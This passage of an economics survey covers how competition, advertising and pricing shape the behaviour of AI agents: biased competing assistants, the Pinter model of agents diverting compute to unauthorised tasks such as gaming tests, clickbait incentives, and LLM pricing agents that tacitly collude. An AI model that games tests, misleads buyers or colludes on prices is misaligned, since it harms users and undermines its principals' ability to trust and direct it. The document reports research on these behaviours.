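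The effect reverses where buyers reward bad conduct, because a firm then shares the gains from its misbehaviour with its rivals. The ordinary case, where buyers punish bad conduct, seems more relevant to listings. If shoppers believe that AI-written descriptions are generally unreliable, a firm that makes its seller agent more accurate gets little credit for it. Certificates that buyers can check for each firm would restore the incentive to improve accuracy.

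### Rivals with different biases

A user may get good advice even if no provider wants to give it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AIs, each of which serves a provider with its own agenda. Their game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a rule for how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a developer releases a model whose behaviour is then fixed.
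2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the AIs.
3. A case arises in which the user knows some of the relevant facts and the AIs know others.
4. The user talks to the AIs and chooses an action.

The providers care about which action she takes and how it turns out. Collina and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of rules where no provider could do better by changing only its own.

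Their main condition is that the user's utility function (a score for how good each action is for her in each situation) lies in or near the convex hull of the providers' utility functions, the set of all weighted averages of those functions. Formally, there must be non-negative weights that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that the weighted average of the providers' utilities plus c is always within ε of the user's utility. No single provider's utility function has to be close to hers, and nobody has to know the weights.

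Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose company A sponsors one AI and company B sponsors another. Each company wants patients to recover, but adds 0.2 to the value of any treatment that uses its own drug and subtracts 0.2 from the value of any treatment that uses its rival's.

| Patient | Drug given | Benefit to patient | Value to company A | Value to company B |
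|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds better to A | A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Responds better to A | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Responds better to B | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Responds better to B | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both companies are badly biased, since each prefers its own drug for every patient. But the average of their values equals the patient's benefit in every row, so ε is zero.

Now suppose the two kinds of patient are equally common and the doctor, who cannot tell them apart, gives everyone drug A. The average benefit is 0.5, company A's value is 0.7 and company B's is 0.3. If company B's AI starts telling the doctor truthfully which patients need which drug, the average benefit and company B's value both rise to 0.6. Company A's value falls to 0.6, but company A cannot prevent this because the doctor now has the information. Giving everyone drug A is therefore not an equilibrium.

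The general proof works the same way. If the user does worse than she would with honest advice, the providers do worse on average too. At least one provider would then gain by becoming honest, and it can bring about the honest outcome by itself as long as the user acts on what she learns, no matter which provider she learns it from. When ε is above zero, the user's utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly loyal AI would give her.

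This first result requires that a loyal AI could teach the user exactly which action is best. Collina and colleagues relax this requirement for a user who reports her beliefs honestly in each round of conversation and usually picks the action that looks best. She still does nearly as well as if she had all the AIs' information, provided that her information overlaps enough with theirs. But the guarantee is very loose for conversations of realistic length. With two possible actions and a 5 percent chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, their formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in her estimates only after more than 100 trillion rounds. Real conversations could go much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show that they do.

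In their third, more practical result, the user tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best, much as a company might try several assistants before subscribing to one. She again gets within 2ε of what a loyal AI would provide, this time without any assumption about how much it could teach her. But she must be able to identify the best AI, which may be difficult if the AIs give biased advice about things she cannot check.

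Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on 1,000 short moral scenarios. They had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini score the scenarios under one prompt, which stood for the user, and under 100 rephrasings of it, which stood for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single AI. On film ratings, where average human ratings stood for the user, the reduction was about 71 percent. On the films, an equal-weighted average did worse than the best single AI.

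The results suggest that many imperfect copies of the same intention can fall on all sides of it, even if none matches it. The results are weaker evidence about commercial bias, because all 100 AIs were the same model with different prompts, and none had anything to sell. Collina and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the test with other personas, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a fan of action films, and with answers to opinion polls. In separate simulations of the game where the user picks one AI, she always did at least as well as the theory predicts.

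The argument fails when all the providers share a bias. Suppose a patient would do slightly better with no drug (0.6) than with either drug (0.5), but both companies add 0.3 to the value of any prescription. Every weighted average of their values then favours prescribing, by 0.8 to 0.6. The constant c cannot change this, because it shifts both values equally. At best, it spreads the 0.3 error evenly across the two options, which gives an ε of 0.15 and a guarantee that the doctor's utility is within 0.3 of the best possible. That guarantee is worthless here, because the worst choice for this patient is only 0.1 below the best. If the doctor would prescribe something by default, neither company gains by telling her that the patient needs nothing, and adding a third drug company would not change that.

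Whether competition aligns AIs with their users therefore depends largely on where the biases come from. Developers' biases towards their own products tend to offset each other, and so do random errors in training if they are independent, which they may not be if developers train on similar data. Developers may also share a commercial aim, such as keeping people talking. The game leaves out that aim because its providers care only about the user's final action and gain nothing from being popular.

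### Prices and neglected work

Users are not the only people whom an agent can fail. An agent may also neglect the work that its own principal wants done, and Pinter examines how far market prices prevent this. In his model, written at the Bank for International Settlements, a firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test, and uses the rest for the firm. It maximises

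m × (the firm's profit) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Here m is the fraction of profit that the agent expects to remain after a possible economy-wide loss, and the second term is its score on the unauthorised task. The constants ψ and b₀ determine how attractive that score is. Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent stops diverting when the profit forgone by diverting one more unit, multiplied by m, equals ψ/(b₀ + b).

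Suppose the agent has 10 units of capacity, ψ and b₀ are both 1, and there is no danger of an economy-wide loss. If one more unit of useful computing would add 0.20 to profit, the agent diverts 4 units, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.20. When agents throughout the economy do this, wages fall and useful computing becomes more profitable. Another unit might now add 0.25, so the agent cuts its diversion to 3. Competition in the labour market has reduced the agent's diversion without any monitoring.

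The risk of a common loss can undo this. If there is a 40 percent chance that half of all output will be destroyed, m is 0.8. The agent then values the 0.25 at only 0.20, but its score on the unauthorised task is unchanged, so it goes back to diverting 4 units.

Because diversion makes a loss more likely, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Suppose losses are rare while agents divert less than half of their capacity, so that m is 0.9, but become so likely above that point that m is 0.3. If agents expect losses to be rare and the marginal value of useful computing is 0.25, they divert about 3.4 units, which keeps losses rare. If they expect losses to be likely, they divert about 7.3 units, which makes losses likely, even if scarcity has raised the marginal value of useful computing to 0.40. Pinter shows that when the probability of a loss is fixed, only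 one level of diversion is an equilibrium.

Firms may also buy the wrong amount of AI capacity, and in an economy with a single sector they can buy too much. Each firm ignores that when all firms expand, wages rise, useful computing becomes less profitable and agents divert more. It also ignores its contribution to the common risk, which harms others directly and encourages their agents to divert. Pinter gives conditions under which a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off.

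With two sectors, firms can buy too little AI capacity in one of them. In Pinter's example, one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want the two together. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The agents in the software sector then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion can fall even though it rises among the agents that make devices. The effect disappears if consumers can easily substitute devices for software. A regulator who taxed AI capacity would need to know which case applied, because in Pinter's numerical example a small charge on one sector raises welfare and the same charge on the other lowers it.

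Better monitoring has mixed effects for a similar reason. If every firm spends more on verifying its agents' work, useful computing increases, wages rise and part of the reduction in diversion is lost. Moving money from new capacity into verification works better in the model, because it lowers diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

To estimate how large these effects might be, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. The models' central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion, in which the common risk adds little, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. Pinter presents this as an exploratory exercise. The values are AI models' judgments about how AI agents are likely to behave, and they cannot replace measurements of what deployed agents do with their computing time.

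For customers, the model offers limited comfort in any case, because its prices also reward a seller agent that lies to buyers profitably.

### Better AI models and worse results

Some researchers doubt that competition serves users well, even when every provider tries to please them. According to Wei, Shi and Zhang's *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), Jagadeesan and colleagues showed in 2023 that competition can reduce social welfare even as predictive models improve. They measured quality by Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve with the information available.

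Suppose, for example, that three assistants each recommend either a comedy or a drama for the evening. Sixty percent of users want a comedy and 40 percent want a drama, but the assistants cannot tell them apart, so each recommends the same thing to all its users. Users go to an assistant that recommends what they want, or choose at random if all three make the same recommendation. If all three recommend comedies, each gets a third of the users. One of them will then switch to dramas, because that gets it the 40 percent who want one. The other two share the remaining 60 percent, and neither gains by switching. Everyone now gets the kind of film they want, even though any one of these assistants alone would be wrong for at least 40 percent of users.

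Better technology then lets the assistants sort users into groups in which 70 percent want the same film, which lowers the Bayes risk from 40 to 30 percent. In each group, an assistant that served the minority would get 30 percent of the users, but it would get a third by recommending the film the majority wants. All three therefore recommend that film, and 30 percent of users get the wrong film from every assistant. The improvement hurts users in this competitive market, though it would have helped a monopolist's users.

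The harm depends on the number of providers and the quality of the technology. With ten assistants, one of them would gain by serving any minority larger than 10 percent, so the 30 percent would have an assistant that suited them. If the assistants' errors fell to 2 percent, very few people would be badly served, however many assistants there were. The example also assumes that assistants have to guess what a user feels like watching, whereas a real assistant can ask her. This may be why the problem seems more serious for systems that make predictions about people without consulting them.

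Wei and colleagues find a similar effect in a market where AI developers supply models, each platform chooses one to offer, and users choose among the platforms. The design company Canva, for instance, builds outside image generators into its product, and its customers never select the underlying model. In the paper's example, two platforms compete for two equally large groups of users. When two models are available, each platform adopts a different one, and users receive an average quality of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

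| Users | Model 1 | Model 2 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Second group | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The scores for models 1 and 2 come from Wei and colleagues, and the scores for the new model are illustrative values that produce the same fall to 0.84. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get. At first, the platform with model 1 serves the first group and earns 0.45, while the platform with model 2 serves the second group and earns 0.40. Once the new model arrives, the first platform adopts it and earns 0.46. If the second platform kept model 2, average quality would be 0.86, the best available. But the second platform can earn 0.42 by also adopting the new model and taking half of both groups, so it switches, and the second group loses the model that suited it best.

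A loss of 0.01 is small, and the example proves only that more choice of models can hurt users, not how often it does. Wei and colleagues find that platforms are more likely to all offer the same model when one group of users is much larger than the rest. Suppose one model beats every other by at least ρ for the main group, and differs from the others by at most Γ for everyone else. It is then an equilibrium for all platforms to offer that model whenever the main group's share is at least 1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ). If Γ and ρ are equal, a main group of two thirds is enough. Adding platforms does not reliably help the minority, since the platforms may converge on the same model or keep switching between models without settling.

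## The view that the outcome depends on who pays: advertising and attention

An assistant that recommends films can win users from its rivals by suggesting films they enjoy. But if advertisers pay for the assistant, its developer earns as much from an evening a user regretted as from one she enjoyed, as long as she kept looking at the screen. Some economists therefore expect competition to improve whatever the paying customer is buying, which is the service itself for a subscriber and users' attention for an advertiser. On this view, equally capable AI agents can serve users well in one market and badly in another because different people pay for them.

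### Users who would stay anyway

Even a firm that charges its users has little reason to consider most of them when it sets quality. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed this problem to the limited information in a price. The price reflects what a product is worth to the marginal user, who is close to leaving, but not how much inframarginal users, who would stay regardless, would value higher quality.

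Suppose a news app costs nothing to run and has three readers, who would pay up to 7, 6 and 5 a month. The publisher earns the most by charging everyone 5, for a total of 15. It could spend 1 on a fact-checking service worth 1 to each of the first two readers and nothing to the third. The service would be worth more than it costs, but the publisher turns it down because its best price would still be 5. Now suppose a livelier front page makes the app worth 0.5 more to the third reader and 0.5 less to each of the others. The publisher can then charge 5.5 and earn 16.5, although the app's total value to readers has fallen from 18 to 17.5.

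Weyl (2010), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, extended this argument to platforms that connect different groups, such as readers and advertisers. A profit-maximising platform considers the benefits one group brings to another only as far as they affect marginal users. Tan and Wright (2018), in a comment on the paper, showed that Weyl had misstated some key formulas. Weyl's results explain a platform's incentive to change a price slightly, but not how far its price is from the best one. Veiga and Weyl apply a related model to newspapers and broadcasting and also find that firms cater to marginal users rather than average ones.

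Advertising makes the problem worse. If the news app is free and advertisers pay for each hour that people spend on it, the fact-checking service earns money only if it makes people read for longer. A better search function that saved every reader ten minutes a day would lose the publisher money unless readers liked it enough to come back and make up the lost time.

### When bait pays

Suppose two publishers each use an AI agent to write posts. Total attention is fixed, and the posts split it in proportion to their pull. An honest post has a pull of 1 and gives its readers a value of 1. A bait post, whose headline overstates its content, has a pull of 1.3 and gives its readers a value of 0.4.

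| Posts | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Average value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Only the first baits | 56.5% | 43.5% | 0.66 |
| Both bait | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |

If advertisers pay for attention, each of the two agents earns more by baiting readers, whatever the other does. When both do so, each again has a 50 percent share, so neither gains and readers are worse off.

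An agent gains more from baiting when it has more rivals. If it starts baiting, it gets 13 percent more attention with one honest rival and 26 percent more with nine. An agent with no rivals already has all the attention, so it would gain nothing unless bait also drew time away from sleep or work.

Now suppose that readers pay in proportion to the value they get. Against an honest rival, an honest agent earns 0.5 and a baiting agent earns 0.226 (56.5 percent of the attention, multiplied by a value of 0.4). Against a baiting rival, an honest agent earns 0.435 and a baiting agent earns 0.2. Each agent therefore earns more by being honest, whatever its rival does, and competition helps readers.

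Many services earn money from both sources. Let r be what advertisers pay for a unit of attention, and p what readers pay for a unit of value. Against an honest rival, bait pays if

(1.3/2.3)(r + 0.4p) > (1/2)(r + p),

which simplifies to r > 4.2p. Against a baiting rival, it pays if r > 3.6p. If r is 4p, two honest agents will stay honest and two baiting agents will keep baiting, so the outcome depends on how the market started. A fairly small payment from readers protects them here because bait attracts only a little more attention and destroys a lot of value. If bait had a pull of 3, it would pay against an honest rival whenever r was above 0.8p.

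Charging readers doesn't help if they have to pay before they can judge what they are buying. If readers can't tell an honest e-book from a misleading one and both cost the same, the one with the more enticing title gets 56.5 percent of the revenue, just as it would under advertising. Only the loss of repeat customers can then deter its publisher from misleading readers. A flat subscription also leaves some incentive to use bait, because a publisher that treats hours of use as a sign that subscribers will renew may instruct its agent to maximise hours, although one that studied why people cancel might not.

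The person who pays may also be someone other than the reader, as when a school buys software for its pupils. And some readers will pay for content that harms others. If a false rumour about a shopkeeper is worth 1 to each of a hundred readers and costs him 500, a publisher paid by those readers has an incentive to print it.

### How much advertising a market carries

Advertisements also take up people's time and patience. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, ask whether broadcasting markets carry too many of them. In their model, two channels broadcast different types of programme for free, each viewer watches at most one channel, and makers of new products pay to reach the viewers. Each advertisement annoys a viewer by γ. The difference between the programmes is τ, the amount a viewer with the strongest tastes would lose by watching the programme they like less.

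An advertisement is worth showing if reaching a viewer is worth more to the advertiser than γ. Let p(a) be what the last of a advertisers would pay per viewer, with the keenest advertisers first. As long as everyone keeps watching, the best number of advertisements is the one at which p(a) = γ. Competing channels instead choose the number at which

R′(a) = (γ/τ)R(a),

where R(a) is the revenue per viewer, a × p(a). The left side of the equation is the extra revenue per viewer from one more advertisement. The right side is the revenue a channel loses when annoyed viewers switch to the other channel.

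Suppose p(a) is 10 − a cents, τ is 24 cents and a programme is worth 40 cents to the viewer it suits best.

| Annoyance per advertisement | Best number | Two competing channels | One owner of both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 cents | 1 | 2 | 3.1 |

The market carries too few advertisements when they are only slightly annoying and too many when they are very annoying. Free channels cannot attract viewers by cutting prices, so they compete by showing fewer advertisements. Each channel is also the only way to reach its own viewers, so it limits advertisements to keep their price up. An owner of both channels shows more advertisements because it keeps viewers who switch between the two. This raises welfare in the first row of the table and lowers it in the second.

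More intense competition does not reliably bring the number of advertisements closer to the best one. If the programmes became more alike and τ fell from 24 to about 10 cents, the channels in the second row would cut their advertisements from 2 to 1, the best number. If τ fell further, they would show too few. Anderson and Coate conclude that the market might reach the best number by chance, but that no economic force pushes it there.

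Letting the channels charge viewers can also leave viewers worse off. In the second row, each channel would cut its advertising to an average of 0.5 per programme and charge 19.25 cents. Viewers would avoid 13.5 cents of annoyance, but each would still lose 5.75 cents overall. The channels would gain 8 cents per viewer, the advertisers would lose about 1.9, and total welfare would rise by about 0.4. Channels demand more from viewers when they can charge, because they earn more from an extra cent of subscription than from advertising that causes an extra cent of annoyance. Anderson and Coate prove that whenever channels use prices and the number of programmes stays the same, viewers and advertisers both lose. Their model takes programme quality as given, so it cannot be used to predict whether a paying audience would get better programmes.

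Advertising revenue can also pay for too many channels. If advertisements annoyed nobody, each channel in the example would earn 12.5 cents per viewer in the whole audience. A second channel would add only 6 cents of enjoyment per viewer, because many people would have been nearly as happy with the first. If the second channel cost 8 cents per viewer to run, it would make a profit but lower welfare, because much of its revenue would come from its rival.

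The analysis changes when people use several services. Anderson and Coate acknowledge that a channel has less power over advertisers if viewers switch between channels, because advertisers can reach those viewers in more than one place. Suppose an advertiser would pay 6 to reach a reader on one site and 7 to reach her on two. If she visits only one site, it can charge 6. If she visits both, each can charge only 1, the extra amount the advertiser would pay to reach her on a second site. Neither site then has much reason to keep advertisements scarce, so readers may see more of them. Each site also earns six times as much from a reader it has to itself, so it has a strong incentive to stop her from visiting the other. As developers add advertising to chatbots, they could have the same incentive to keep users away from other AI assistants.

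### What people gain from advertising

Advertising lets people use a service they would not pay for. A subscription excludes these people even when serving them would cost almost nothing, which creates a deadweight loss. Paul Samuelson raised this objection to charging for television in 1958. Anderson and Coate find that, because of this loss, charging viewers can be worse for welfare than advertising when the advertisements are not very annoying.

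Advertisements can also tell people about products they want. In the first row of the table, the four advertisements that the competing channels carry create 24 cents of value per viewer after subtracting the annoyance, while the best number of advertisements would create 32 cents. In the main version of the model, this gain goes entirely to sellers and channels, because sellers charge buyers the most they would pay. In an extension where buyers keep some of it, viewers mind advertisements less and channels carry more of them.

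New sellers have the most to gain from advertising because few buyers know about them. A new phone charger company has no reviews, so a marketplace or buyer agent that ranks products by their reviews will put its charger near the bottom. Suppose the charger is as good as the market leader's and costs 7 instead of 9. If an advertisement costs the company 1 per sale, each buyer it persuades to switch from the leader still saves 2, and the leader is under pressure to lower its price. This benefit shrinks if the leader can outbid the newcomer for advertising space, and it disappears if the advertisement is false.

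### Rivalry that uses up the prize

Business stealing can consume most of the value that rivals are competing for. Economists often analyse this with a contest named after Gordon Tullock, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The bait example divides attention in the same way, with pull in place of spending. If a rival spends x, all rivals together spend X and the prize is V, its expected profit is

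V(x/X) − x.

If each rival's chance of winning a prize worth V equals its share of total spending, a rival that spends x out of a total of X gains from spending more as long as V(X − x)/X² is greater than 1. With n equal rivals, each therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each expects a profit of 1. If all ten agreed to spend 1 each, each would still have a one-in-ten chance of winning and would expect a profit of 9.

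Cheaper sales copy from AI would not necessarily reduce this waste. If the cost of writing halves, the two rivals write twice as much and still spend 50 between them. Unequal rivals waste less. If one has to spend four times as much as the other for the same effect, each spends 16, or 32 in total. A market that one very capable seller agent dominates could therefore waste less on copy, though buyers might pay higher prices.

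In the contest model, the prize is fixed and spending produces nothing useful. Both assumptions are too pessimistic when better ad copy helps buyers find better products.

Waste can also occur when users pay for the service themselves. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that sell access to language models and charge for the amount of text generated, including reasoning the user never sees. A provider can make a model generate more text before it answers, which usually improves the answer but also raises the price. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, adjusted how much it reasoned for each query.

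In their example, two providers answer questions such as how to diagnose a patient from medical records. The first can be 70 percent accurate at a cost of $0.25 or 90 percent accurate at $1. The second can be 50 percent accurate at a cost of $0.50 or 95 percent accurate at $10. Both charge 25 percent more than their costs, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user. The second provider's best option for her is the less accurate one, which gains her only $0.375. Either of the first provider's options gains her more, so she chooses the first provider however much computation it uses.

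| First provider | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little computation | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Much computation | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The first provider uses more computation because this quadruples its profit, even though the extra accuracy costs $0.75 to produce and is worth only $0.40. Here, unlike in the Tullock contest, a stronger rival would reduce the waste. If the second provider could offer the user a gain of $0.60, the first would have to use less computation to keep her. The example also depends on the fact that the user cannot choose the amount of computation.

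Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a market in which nine providers served small Llama and Qwen models to users with school maths problems. The providers could generate up to 64 answers to each question and submit the one a scoring model rated highest. Total welfare was 16 percent below the best possible. In a second market, with three small reasoning models, the loss was only 0.6 percent. The researchers measured accuracy on real test questions but assumed the profit margin and the value of a correct answer, so these percentages may not apply to commercial services.

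They propose an auction in which providers bid a quality and a price, and the user pays the winner the value of its answer minus the gain that the runner-up offered her. Providers then do best by choosing the efficient amount of computation and bidding their true cost. In the medical example, this restores the total to $1.15, but the user pays $0.90 and gains only $0.50, slightly less than before. In the simulations, though, users' gains rose by 29 percent in the first market and 2.8 percent in the second. The auction needs someone to verify the quality of the answers, which is easier for maths than for advice.

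### Clickbait and quality in the same post

Good posts also attract clicks, so rewarding engagement does not reward bait alone. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can put both quality and bait into a single post. Each creator chooses a level of quality q and a level of bait g, at a cost of q + γg. Here γ is the cost of bait relative to quality, and it is less than 1. The post's engagement score is q + g, and a user who reads it gets a benefit of

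α + q − g/t.

In this formula, α is the benefit from a post made with no effort, and t is the user's tolerance for bait. The platform shows her the post with the highest engagement score, leaving out any that would give her a negative benefit. The creator of the chosen post earns 1.

Because users reject posts with a negative benefit, creators who use a lot of bait must also provide quality. If α and t are both 1, a post with zero quality can contain at most 1 unit of bait, while a post with 3 units of bait needs quality of at least 2. The model therefore predicts that the posts with the most bait will also tend to have the highest quality.

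Immorlica and colleagues tested this prediction on survey data that Milli and colleagues (2023) collected from 1,730 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They measured a tweet's bait by how angry its author seemed to the reader, and its quality by its number of likes. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the rank correlation was weak (0.13 in Twitter's algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed). Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them directly.

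With two creators, and with α and t both equal to 1, the model implies the following averages for the post that the user sees:

| How the platform ranks posts | Quality | Bait | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| By engagement, if bait is free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, if bait costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

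Under random ranking, creators make no effort because it would not get them more readers. When adding bait takes no effort, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality. But creators also add bait until the user's benefit is zero, so she is worse off than under random ranking. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance for bait and α is positive, engagement ranking is always worse for them than random ranking. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either system.

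When bait costs more to produce, quality falls, because creators still need bait to compete and have less left to spend on the content. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. In the example, however, the user benefits slightly more when bait is expensive, because she sees less of it, even though quality is lower. Publishing the formula could therefore improve the posts and still leave her worse off. If bait cost more than quality, which the model rules out, creators would stop using bait and the user's benefit would be 1.67.

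If users fall into N groups with very different tolerances, each creator may aim at only one group. The reward for winning is then much smaller, so creators invest less in quality. In some cases, average quality is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. Total engagement can also be lower than under quality ranking, so even a platform funded by advertising might do better by rewarding quality, if it could measure it.

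Engagement ranking can be better for users than random ranking when there are two groups with similar tolerances, probably because creators who want to keep the stricter group have to make posts that the more tolerant group enjoys. Immorlica and colleagues find this result only in the watch-time version of their model, and even there random ranking is better for users if the groups' tolerances differ enough.

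The model may make engagement ranking look better than it is, because the model's users know how much they will benefit from a post before they read it. Real clickbait works by misleading people about this, so it can leave them worse off than if they hadn't read it.

### Evidence from social platforms

On large social platforms, AI systems decide which posts each user sees, often by predicting which will get a reaction. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and about tweets from a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified angry tweets and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have favoured views they already agreed with.

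This is good evidence that engagement can diverge from what people say they want, at least in politics. It is weaker evidence that advertising causes this, because a platform funded by subscriptions might also rank posts by engagement to keep its subscribers. Users' answers are also an imperfect measure of their welfare, since some people may not admit that they enjoy angry arguments. An AI agent that writes posts would face the same incentives as a human author, and developers could strengthen those incentives by training the agent on engagement.

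Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a problem that charging users would not solve. In experiments with real money, they measured how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. On the standard measure, which takes other people's use of a platform as given, both platforms made students better off. When they also counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the effect on welfare was negative. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

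These preferences are consistent if people who leave a platform by themselves are socially excluded, which Bursztyn and colleagues give as an example of the harm to non-users. Suppose that, compared with the platform not existing, a student would be $10 worse off if everyone used it and $50 worse off if everyone but her used it. She would demand $40 to leave by herself, but would pay $10 for everyone to leave together. The standard measure counts the $40 as a benefit of the platform.

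The experiments covered only college students, who may suffer more from being left out than older users do. But the trap does not depend on advertising. If the platform dropped its advertisements and charged a subscription, the student in the example would pay up to 40 for something she wishes did not exist. A rival that treated her better would struggle to win her over unless her friends moved too.

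## The view that the danger is too little competition: collusion among pricing agents

Many economists worry that agents that set prices will compete too little, whereas clickbait and wasteful advertising come from sellers competing hard for the same customers. Two pricing agents that never communicate may each find that undercutting the other is unprofitable, and buyers may then pay almost as much as they would to a monopolist. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is harder to prosecute than a cartel because there may be no agreement to uncover.

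### How prices stay high without an agreement

Two shops sell identical phone chargers, which cost them 4 each. Ten customers a month buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge 9, each earns 25 a month. If one cuts its price to 8, it sells to all ten customers and earns 40 that month. But if its rival then drops to 5, and both shops charge that price from then on, each earns only 5 a month.

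Let δ again be what a profit of 1 next month is worth today. Staying at 9 is worth 25/(1 − δ), while cutting is worth 40 + 5δ/(1 − δ), so staying is better if δ is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. The shops don't have to speak to each other, because each only has to expect its rival to answer a cut with a cut. The same patience that kept Klein and Leffler's seller honest makes buyers here pay 4 more for every charger.

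With five shops, each earns only 10 a month at the high price but could still earn 40 by cutting its price, so δ has to be at least 0.79. Speed makes collusion easier, because if pricing agents check each other's prices every hour, a cut brings an hour of extra sales instead of a month's. Public prices, which help buyers compare offers, also help sellers spot a cut.

This calculation shows that a high price can last, but not that agents will reach it. Prices close to cost can last too, since neither shop gains by raising its price alone. The outcome depends on how the agents learn.

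### Agents that avoid price wars

The modern debate began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple AI programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price by trial and error. Nobody told them to cooperate, but after long training they settled on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than independent competitors would reach in a single round. If one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and the punishment faded over several rounds. The practical threat seemed limited, because such programs take a long time to train and competitors can easily exploit them.

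Language models need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same market, where two firms sell slightly different products that cost 1 to make. Competitive firms would charge 1.47 in a single round, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each agent read both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents could communicate only through prices, unlike those in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, some of which formed price cartels.

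Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt also told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and another added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought profits close to the monopoly level, and the second led to an average price of 1.69. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues also report results for the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

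A possible reason is that agents given the first prompt mentioned price wars more often in their notes, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

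The actual retaliation was mild. Under the first prompt, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. If this estimate also holds for large and lasting cuts, a firm that dropped from 1.92 to 1.60 would earn about 38 a round instead of 34, even after its rival had fully adjusted. The agents may therefore have been more cautious than they needed to be. When Fish and colleagues matched the two prompts against each other, the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more. A principal who experimented with prompts might well switch to that one, so the selection pressure that threatens honest sellers could help buyers here. Prices would not fall all the way, because two agents with the undercutting prompt still charged 1.69.

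### What the agent can see

High prices are hardest to sustain when goods are identical, because the smallest cut wins every customer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of this kind. In each round, buyers purchase 1,000 units from the cheaper of two firms, or half from each if the prices match. A unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Most of the agents choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, and the lowest three, up to 0.126, count as competitive.

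Bichler and colleagues first paired seven standard learning algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves for ten million rounds. Most pairings ended at competitive prices, and the main exceptions involved UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has rarely tried. Prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in 5 of the 7 with it. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises its total reward over time, moved towards competitive prices in 5 of its 7 pairings, so aiming for long-run profit was not enough to keep prices high.

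They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in two ways. In the first, which follows the design of Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the full record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets a price every round. In the second, the agent sees a summary of how each of its own prices has performed, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 rounds, it assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and a program uses those probabilities to draw a price each round until the next update. Two agents that saw the full record kept prices close to the maximum, while two that saw only the summary quickly brought them down.

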